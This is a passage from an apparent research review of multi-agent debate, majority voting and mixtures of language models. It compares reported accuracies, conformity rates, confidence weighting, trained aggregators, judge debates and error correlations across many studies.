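Right answers were nevertheless more persuasive than wrong ones. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, wrong copies facing a right majority switched to its answer 79% of the time, while right copies facing a wrong majority switched 24% of the time. On MMLU-Hard the rates were 89% and 60%. This is evidence against the martingale theorem's assumption that right and wrong answers have equal influence, although some of the wrong copies might have corrected themselves without debate. Switches to a right majority do little to improve the vote's result, because that majority would have won anyway. Debate improves the result only when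 a right minority persuades enough of the other copies.

### Larger and reasoning models

The ceilings were even lower for stronger models. For Qwen2.5-32B under debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated ceilings of 1.04 on MMLU-Hard, 1.30 on GSM-Hard and 1.03 on GPQA. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which they ran in teams of up to five, the ceiling on MMLU-Hard was 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google, had ceilings of about 1.05 on GSM-Hard and 1.16 on GPQA.

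They conclude that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. But a single Qwen3-8B copy already answered 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly, and copies that are usually right must usually agree, so a perfect model would have a ceiling of exactly 1 even with no conformity.

Accuracy results for the same models are mixed. In a smaller test in *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard after debating and 63.0% after revising alone, and no team changed its answer in the last round of debate. Reasoning copies of Qwen3-8B did better from debate on MMLU-Hard:

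| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | GSM-Hard (%) | MMLU-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Vote on ten first answers | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Ten copies revising alone | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| Ten copies debating | 72.0 | 90.0 |

Debate's three-point lead over revising alone is about three questions out of 100, so it may be chance. But in both rounds of that debate, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Agreement rose to 98% and accuracy rose too, although the debate would have looked like a loss if judged by the effective number alone.

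### Do other experiments agree?

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had earlier reported that debate turns right answers into wrong ones. They compared a vote before debate with a vote after two rounds, using 100 questions per test and five random seeds. The table gives their results for groups of three copies of one model.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) | GSM8K, before and after (%) |
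|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |

Debate lowered six of the nine scores. Most of the losses were in the two weaker models, and GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. Across all groups, including those that mixed different models, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to drop a right answer when no other member of the group shared it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these losses.

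Wynn and colleagues agree with Bertalanič and Fortuna that debate often fails to improve the vote, but the two teams' results differ on individual answers. On GSM-Hard, changes from wrong to right were far more common for Qwen. The balance between r and a may explain part of the difference, because groups that begin with mostly right answers have more right answers to lose, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies began with mostly wrong ones. Wynn and colleagues had no group that revised alone, so they could not tell how many right answers the copies would have lost without debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes a design that could measure this. It compares copies that reconsider without peers, copies that see only the peers' answers, and copies that also see the reasoning.

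More recent tests support the main result. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with a vote on the copies' first answers and with having each copy reflect separately, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It found that debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous errors. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three debating copies beat a single copy by 3 to 7 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on average over 23 small models. Debate had no advantage over a vote among nine separate answers, which beat it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA.

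There is less evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran only a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 97.0% on MMLU-Hard. Their formula predicted that a team would add almost nothing, so they did not test one. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat in the roles of sceptic, advocate and subject expert. The copies debated for two rounds whether a given piece of evidence supported a claim. Debate did not consistently help or fail across the tasks. All three copies had the same evidence, so the discussion could not supply a fact missing from it.

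A physics competition entry had a similar result, though it used three different models instead of copies. In *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026), a vote among GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 72.0% to 79.5%, and further rounds of debate produced no net gain in correct answers.

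## Changing the debate so that right answers gain ground

In these experiments, letting copies read each other's answers rarely worked better than voting or having each copy revise its own answer alone, but the procedure may be at fault rather than the copies. Nobody had trained the copies to judge what they read, and a vote gives a careful solution no more weight than a careless one. The right answer is often among the copies' answers but loses the vote, so a procedure that gave right answers more influence could do better with the same model. The hardest test for any such change is a question that nearly every copy gets wrong at first. It also matters whether the change makes better use of what the copies already know or brings in outside information.

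### Locking in right answers

Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version of debate, in which a program with the answer key locks in each copy's answer once it is correct. After five rounds, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.9% on the seven tests, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote on the first answers.

Nobody has the answer key in practice, so two versions of the debate use the majority's answer instead. In one, a copy keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, each copy adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers afresh. These versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8% accuracy after five rounds. Both beat ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote on average after any number of rounds. They add no information and mainly pull the debate back towards the result of the vote.

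The ideal version also shows how persistent shared errors can be. On HH-RLHF, where each question has two options, it scored only 59.7% after five rounds. Each copy had six chances to answer correctly, and it kept the right answer once it gave it. Copies guessing at random would almost always have found the right answer, yet on about 40% of the questions most copies never gave it.

### Weighting answers by confidence

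The method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* is to have each copy state its confidence, so that confident answers can count for more. The urn model shows why this could work. Suppose a copy's urn holds S balls, a share p of them for the right answer, and the copy reads one answer that is right with probability p. A right answer adds a balls and a wrong one adds b. The expected change in the share of right balls is

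p(1 − p) × [a/(S + a) − b/(S + b)]

If a equals b, the expected share of right answers stays the same, as in the martingale theorem. If right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones, a is larger than b and the expected share rises, and it falls if wrong answers come with more confidence.

The paper proves a more general version, though one step replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which is only approximately equal. A bigger difficulty is that confidence must track correctness on each question. Over a whole test, a model may be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, yet still be most confident in the wrong answer on the hardest questions. Weighting by confidence would then strengthen the shared error on those questions.

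The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They first trained each model to match its confidence to the share of its own samples that agreed on the answer, which is also high when the samples share an error. They then used official answers to reward confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. On a set of hard questions, the trained models gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one about 76% of the time, up from 58% for Qwen and 64% for Llama. The share of samples that agreed was more informative than stated confidence, as it was higher for the right answer 85% of the time.

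A final stage trained the copies to use each other's confidence when they revised. During this stage, the copies began to ignore the other replies and write only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical".

They also made the first answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five with as many different answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. However, this method discards the vote count, so a majority answer loses its lead whether it is right or wrong. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all different mistakes, only one of the five chosen answers is right, and the copies have to identify it on its merits.

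The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained to use confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers, trained to use confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

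The best methods beat the vote by about two points. But the vote used untrained copies and fewer answers, and the paper gives no score for a vote among the trained copies. Some of the lead may therefore come from the training and the extra answers.

In one debate printed in the paper, the right answer won although only one of the five copies chose it at first. The question was which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. Two copies chose the waning crescent, two chose the full moon, and one chose the third quarter, which is correct. After reading the other answers, one of the copies that had chosen the full moon switched to the third quarter, writing that the reasoning for it was particularly strong. Confidence does not explain the switch, because the right answer had a confidence of 2 and the others had 2 or 3.

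### Training a model to criticise what it reads

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, the training targets the ability to compare solutions. For each mathematics problem:

1. the model writes eight solutions, and a program checks the final answers;
2. the program puts two of the solutions into a new prompt, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common;
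3. the model reads both and writes several new solutions, which the program also checks;
4. training makes the successful solutions from both stages more likely.

The table compares self-debate training, using the two most common answers, with ordinary training on the same problems. In each test, five copies voted on their first answers, then debated for one round and voted again. The scores are averages over MATH500, two years of the AIME competition, and the AMC 2023 competition.

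| Model | Ordinary training, vote (%) | Ordinary training, debate (%) | Self-debate training, vote (%) | Self-debate training, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

A round of debate made almost no difference after ordinary training, but it added 4.9 points for the largest model after self-debate training. The comparison had no group that revised alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading another copy's solution.

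Debate also used ten answers per problem and the vote used five, so the fair comparison would be a vote among ten. A larger vote by the same trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, more than the debate, but it used 32 answers per problem on AIME and AMC.

The researchers' version of the urn model predicts that each further round of debate will add less than the one before. In the earlier example, the copy's own critique raised the belief from 0.60 to 0.67. If each later critique were better than the copy's current belief by the same margin, the next two rounds would add only 0.04 and 0.03, because each critique would go into a fuller urn. In the experiments, accuracy on most of the tests rose in the early rounds and then fell.

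This method brings in outside information, since the official answers shape the model's weights during training. But the training discards any problem on which all eight first solutions are wrong, because the model learns from the contrast between right and wrong solutions. The model therefore gets little training in recovering from a mistake that every copy makes.

### Writing a final answer instead of counting votes

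Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, replaced the vote with an aggregator, a model that reads all the solutions and writes a final answer. They told it in the prompt that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the aggregator on sets of eight solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it when its final answer was right.

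The table averages their results on four competition exams of 30 problems each, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The last column shows how often at least one of the eight solutions was right.

| Source of the eight solutions | One copy (%) | Vote (%) | Untrained aggregator (%) | Trained aggregator (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
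| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

When given solutions from its own base model, the trained aggregator beat the vote by four points, closing about a third of the oracle gap. Training the model to solve the same problems directly raised a single copy's score by only 1.5 points, so most of the gain came from learning to combine solutions. To beat the vote, the aggregator must have been right on at least some sets where the majority was wrong.

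It can even succeed when all eight solutions are wrong. In one geometry problem about the area of a region, it worked out the correct answer, 510, which none of the solutions gave. It almost gave up this answer when it noticed that the others included 15, 28 and 508. In its reasoning, it considered switching to 508 and wrote that it was not sure.

Such rescues seem uncommon when the copies mostly agree. Zhao and colleagues found that the aggregator's lead over the vote was largest when few of the eight answers matched. When most of them matched, which is when a shared error would be most widespread, the aggregator did about as well as the vote overall.

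The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. The trained aggregator, which reasons at length, scored only 19.9% after reading eight short solutions, most of them wrong. One untrained copy of the same model, also reasoning at length, scores 33.0% without reading any solutions. The aggregator probably relies on the solutions it is given and seldom starts over. In the main experiment it wrote about 3,400 tokens per problem, compared with about 10,800 for a solution from scratch.

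Training only on sets where the majority was wrong does not solve this. An aggregator trained that way averaged 41.7%, no better than the vote. Adding sets with a right majority, equal to 5% of the wrong-majority sets, raised its score to 45.7%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model succeeds too rarely on the wrong-majority sets to learn much from them alone.

### Two advocates and a judge

Another way to stop a popular error from winning is to make one copy argue against it and have a judge decide between the two sides, which is the older meaning of debate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the text too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence.

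Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate version, another copy then agreed or disagreed with that answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the second copy improved the judge's score, which is the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

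| Model that solves and criticises | Judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

A second copy of the same model can therefore notice errors that the first one made. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

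Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first verdict. If the critic makes the same mistake, it will agree with the wrong answer.

Assigning sides avoids that problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had to defend a true statement about a scientific or technical development and another a false one. This way, one copy always argues for the right answer, even if every copy would have chosen the wrong one. But the researchers had to supply the pair of statements, which is easy for a yes/no question and much harder for an open one.

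Human judges became more accurate after such debates, but not after questioning a single advocate (51% before, 49% after). Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

Adding more model judges did not significantly improve the verdicts either. When a panel of copies of one model discussed the case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct one. This happened even when the correct minority was more confident.

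### When most copies share the mistake

Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024) explains why a widespread misconception is hard to correct. It uses the same kind of model as the Bayesian argument for debate, and in that model enough repeated mistakes can outweigh a correct solution.

They prove that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more debaters share a misconception, and that the chance of another round changing the leading interpretation approaches zero as identical copies are added. Their experiment suggests that repetition also sways real models. When they planted the same answer in more of the eleven replies, models gave that answer more often.

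One way to improve debate is to keep only replies that differ from each other and seem relevant, and to have a model list and correct the errors in each one. With six copies of Llama-3-8B, this raised accuracy on arithmetic to 48%, from 33% with ordinary debate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the gains over ordinary debate ranged from zero to six points across four models, and each score had a margin of error of about three points. The main results do not include a majority vote for comparison, so it is unclear whether the improved debates would beat one.

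*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) raises a more general objection. A copy should switch only when its first answer was wrong, so blocking only the harmful switches requires a way to tell whether that answer was right, and the available signals are only partly reliable. Across six model families, the best of them, such as stated confidence or token probabilities, ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 64% to 89% of the time. The trained confidence in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* did so about 76% of the time.

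A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful switches also blocked most of the helpful ones. Changing the model's internal activations to make it trust its first answer more also reduced both kinds of switch. The reasons the model wrote for switching did not help distinguish harmful switches from helpful ones.

Imperfect self-knowledge can still raise average accuracy, since in the urn model right answers need only slightly more influence than wrong ones. But it may not be enough on the hardest questions. In Hu's group experiments on TruthfulQA, groups that began mostly right reached a right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Hu estimates that a filter would need to score about 96% on the same measure of self-knowledge to prevent these agreements on wrong answers.

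Hu's main tests showed models how many peers had chosen another answer, and sometimes how confident those peers were, but never their arguments. The tests are therefore weaker evidence against methods in which copies read full solutions. After reading a correct derivation, a copy can reject its wrong first answer, even one it gave with full confidence. Hu accepts that working through the problem again, using a tool or looking up evidence can provide the missing information.

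Varied answers also helped in Hu's tests. Models gave up right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all gave the same wrong answer as when the peers disagreed among themselves. Starting a debate from varied answers can therefore protect a right answer that at least one copy has found, even if no copy knows which answer is right.

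## Replacing copies with different models

A vote among copies of one model can fail because most of the copies give the same wrong answer. A different model may tend to give a different wrong answer, so a vote that combines both models can succeed where a vote among copies of either one fails. Suppose models A and B each answer a question correctly 40% of the time, and otherwise A gives the wrong answer X and B gives the wrong answer Y. With enough copies, a vote among copies of A will pick X, and a vote among copies of B will pick Y. In an even mixture, the right answer gets 40% of the votes and X and Y get 30% each, so the right answer wins.

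Mixing models can't help when only one answer is drawn, because a mixture's average score is never higher than its best member's. But it can raise the voting limit, as the example shows. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B has a limit of 90.0% and the smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B about 73%, but Komiyama and colleagues reached 93.3% with a weighted vote between the two models. The gain is one problem, 28 instead of 27, and it might not carry over to another exam because they chose the weights using the official answers.

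### Twelve answers from one model, chosen by three others

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the two kinds of agreement directly. Qwen3-235B answered each question twelve times, and Liu chose among the twelve answers first by majority vote and then by agreement with other models. For the second method, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the question once without seeing Qwen's answers, and a program returned the Qwen answer that most of them had also reached. Qwen's vote count only broke ties.

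| Test (questions) | Qwen's own vote (%) | Chosen by the other models (%) | At least one of the twelve right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

On AIME 2024, the other models picked a right answer on 17 problems, compared with 11 for Qwen's vote. They chose correctly on every problem that Qwen had solved at least once. The gain on OlympiadBench, 48 problems out of 674, is firmer evidence because the test is much larger. On GPQA the difference was five questions, which could be chance.

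The other models may have helped because they were better at the problems rather than because they made different mistakes. When Liu repeated the experiment with twelve answers from DeepSeek, DeepSeek's own vote scored 63.3% on AIME 2024. Replacing the Qwen copies with DeepSeek copies therefore raised the number of problems solved by eight, while having other models choose among Qwen's answers raised it by six. When Liu had the four models answer directly and vote, they scored 70%, and removing Qwen raised the score to 77%.

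A fairer comparison holds average accuracy fixed. Liu compared votes among copies, averaged over the four models, with votes among different models drawn from the same four. On AIME 2024, the different models scored 13.3 points higher with two voters, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

The result for two voters is suspicious. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, the accuracy of their vote is exactly the average of their individual accuracies, however different their errors are. A gain of 13 points must therefore have another cause, such as a rule for ties that favours right answers or stronger models, or individual accuracies that were not equal. Liu's formula for the accuracy of a vote assumes that ties go to the right answer. If the experiment treated ties the same way, the gains for three and four voters are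 also too large.

### Why the scores are so low

Liu's Qwen3-235B scored 33.3% on both AIME 2025 and GPQA, even with twelve votes. It should do much better. In Komiyama and colleagues' data, a single copy of a much smaller Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on AIME 2025 and 72.0% on GPQA.

Liu does not explain the gap, but the prompt may help explain it. Each model had to write numbered steps and end each one with a named quantity and its value. If the models wrote these steps without reasoning at length first, they would lose most of their ability to solve competition problems. GPQA also seems to have been harder than usual because the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing among four options. Liu describes the grading as matching letters, but the GPQA answers quoted in the paper are phrases and numbers.

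The experiment therefore gives evidence mainly about models performing well below their best, and little about models that already solve nearly all of AIME.

### Mistakes that the whole panel makes

Liu derives a formula for how often all M models on a panel give the same wrong answer. It assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model and varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With a for the models' average accuracy, ρ for their error correlation, s for the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, and k = 1/ρ − 1, the formula is

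s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

Multiplying the bracketed terms gives the chance that all M models are wrong. If they are all wrong, s^M is the chance that they all pick the popular mistake.

For the four models on GPQA, Liu measured ρ = 0.46 and s = 0.49. If their average accuracy is about 0.3, then k is 1.17 and the four brackets are 0.70, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92. The product of the brackets is 0.48, so all four models should be wrong on about 48% of the questions. Multiplying this by 0.49^4, which is 0.058, gives the share of questions on which all four should choose the same wrong answer, about 2.8%. They did so on six of the 198 questions, or 3.0%. With independent errors, the same calculation gives 1.4%.

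Even those six questions overstate the problem. Liu found that two of the unanimous answers were right but in a format the grader rejected. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the official answer gives the same energy per gram. In a fourth, they named the 21-centimetre hydrogen line where the official answer is cold atomic gas, which absorbs that line. The other two were the clearest shared errors. All four models made the same simplifying assumption when counting a particle's revolutions in an accelerator, and all four left the same details out of a chemical structure.

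Liu calls the formula's result a floor on the error, but it is a poor guide to how well a vote can do because it covers only unanimous mistakes. On GPQA, the four models shared a wrong answer on 3% of the questions, but their vote was wrong on 63%. The result also shrinks towards zero with s^M as the panel grows, even though the voting limit remains.

### How much of the correlation comes from being copies

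Liu also measured the error correlation for three kinds of group, over whole tests.

| Group | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Qwen models of different sizes | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Models from different developers | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Replacing copies with models from different developers removes about a third of the correlation, going by these averages. This raises the ceiling from 1.5 independent voters to 2.1, according to the formula for the effective number of voters. Much of the remaining correlation probably comes from questions that are hard for every model. The correlation fell far more on AIME 2024 than on GPQA, which is consistent with the larger gain on AIME.

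Models from different developers also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

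More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Stanford data, two language models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Sharing a developer raises that rate by only two percentage points in the Stanford data and by about seven in the Hugging Face data. Models with the same architecture also agreed more often.

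As on HLE, some of these shared errors may be right answers marked wrong. Such answers make up a growing share of a model's supposed mistakes as it improves. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. As in the earlier test with random strings, agreement does not show where a shared tendency came from.

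Models with different brand names may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

### Mixed teams that debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna, in their study of teams of up to thirty, also ran debates with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. Mixing models lowered c, the constant in their formula that sets the ceiling on the effective number. Compared with all-Qwen teams, c fell from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard, from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA. They conclude that, of the changes they tested, only using different models raises the ceiling.

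On MMLU-Hard, a c of 0.54 implies an effective number of 1.8 for a team of thirty, but the observed teams reached only 1.34. All-Qwen teams are the least varied of the three kinds, so comparing mixed teams with them favors the mixed teams. The table gives the effective number for the largest teams. Here, that number counts distinct answers after a debate.

| Team | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
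| All Qwen | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| All Llama | 1.21 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| All Ministral | 1.39 | 2.45 | 1.56 |
| Equal mixture | 1.34 | 2.25 | 1.27 |

The mixture was less varied than a team of Ministral copies on every test. Part of the apparent benefit of mixing comes from having fewer Qwen copies. The mixed teams may have answered a slightly different set of questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

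Comparing pairs within the mixed teams avoids this problem. After debating, two copies of the same model had an average agreement of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two different models had 0.76. Different models kept only slightly more of their differences than copies did.

### How many approvals to require

A simple majority may be the wrong rule for the many panels that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a piece of code. Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models for *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The models checked factual claims, solutions to math problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions.

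Li and Hai assume that each voter gives an item a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cut-off. They estimate the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the votes. For voters who approve half of the items, a correlation of 0.6 between scores means about 0.41 between votes. Repeated samples from one model had a median score correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three copies was hardly better than one. For open models from different families, the average score correlation was about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't.

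If hidden scores follow a bell curve, then a majority of unlimited voters, each right with probability p, is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x and ρ is the correlation between scores. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this is about 14%, down from 20% for one voter. Like Turkmen and colleagues' error floor, this result depends on the bell-curve assumption.

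Correlation most weakens strict rules, such as requiring every reviewer to approve a program. Suppose five reviewers each approve 25% of bad programs. If they were independent, all five would approve about 0.1% of bad programs. With a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, all five would approve about 5%.

In theory, unanimous approval can be a worse sign than approval by a large majority. This can happen if some bad items fool every reviewer, while at least one reviewer usually objects to a good item.

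To find out how much this matters in practice, Li and Hai estimated accuracies and correlations from half of the items, used them to choose how many approvals to require, and tested that choice on the other half. They scored each rule by the share of good items it rejected plus a weighted share of the bad items it accepted. The weights ranged from 0.25 to 4, to cover cases where accepting a bad item is less or more serious than rejecting a good one.

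| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for correlation changed the threshold in 41% of cases but produced less than a fifth of the total improvement. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold to how serious each kind of mistake is and how accurate the reviewers are, which a user can do without measuring correlations.

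### When the best model beats the vote

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 19 more questions correctly on its own, scoring 90.5%. The researchers attribute the vote's lower score to correlated errors and conclude that majority voting does not help.

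The errors were certainly correlated. The 15 models averaged 74.5%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote scored only ten points above the average, though it still beat all but the best four models. A user would need to know in advance that Gemini was the best at Colombian law to choose it instead of the vote.

In the same study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group "knows" the answers, but fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. They also report that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, which would raise the average.

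Weaker models can make a majority vote less accurate than the strongest model alone, even when errors are fully independent. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two models that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 86.8% of the time. If the two weaker models are instead each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time.

The break-even point has a simple form. Let p be the best model's accuracy and q that of the other two. The vote rescues the best model when it is wrong and the others are both right, which happens with probability (1 − p)q². It overrules the best model wrongly with probability p(1 − q)². The two are equal when

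q / (1 − q) = √(p / (1 − p))

If the best model is 90% accurate, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the others need odds of at least 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. Shared errors raise this requirement because they make the others less likely to be right when the best model is wrong.

### More answers from the best model

The same trade-off appears when a model combines the answers into a new one, instead of a vote choosing among them. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged open models in layers, where each model reads all the answers from the layer before and writes its own. Their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a system's replies to reference replies from GPT-4. GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

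*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the different models were necessary. In a two-layer version, six models wrote one answer each and Qwen1.5-110B combined them, scoring 59.1%. When the best of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, wrote all six answers instead, the score rose to 65.7%. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, while the six models averaged about 37%, so the mixed answers were more varied but much worse on average.

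This is weaker evidence for copies than it seems, because a model other than WizardLM combined WizardLM's answers. A test on MMLU's multiple-choice questions shows why that could matter. Qwen2-7B combined the answers each time, and it is almost as accurate on these questions as Llama-3.1-8B, at 66.2% and 66.4% respectively.

| Six answers written by | Accuracy after Qwen2-7B combines them (%) |
|---|---|
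| Qwen2-7B | 69.0 |
| Three each | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 |

The first row is the only one without a second model, and it has the lowest score. Li, Lin and colleagues nevertheless count the last row as a win for a single model.

They also measured how much variety and accuracy each contribute, using about 70 mixtures on each of three tests. Both helped on every test, but accuracy helped more. Raising the average accuracy of the answers by one standard deviation raised the final score by 2.6 to 4.7 points. Raising their variety by one standard deviation, with accuracy held fixed, raised the score by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

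A mixture of models beats copies of the best model when the other models are nearly as good and make different mistakes. One experiment started by combining thirty answers from Qwen2-7B to each MMLU question. Adding answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which was equally accurate on this test, raised accuracy by about two points. Adding answers from a DeepSeek coding model that scored five points lower instead reduced accuracy by more than one and a half points.
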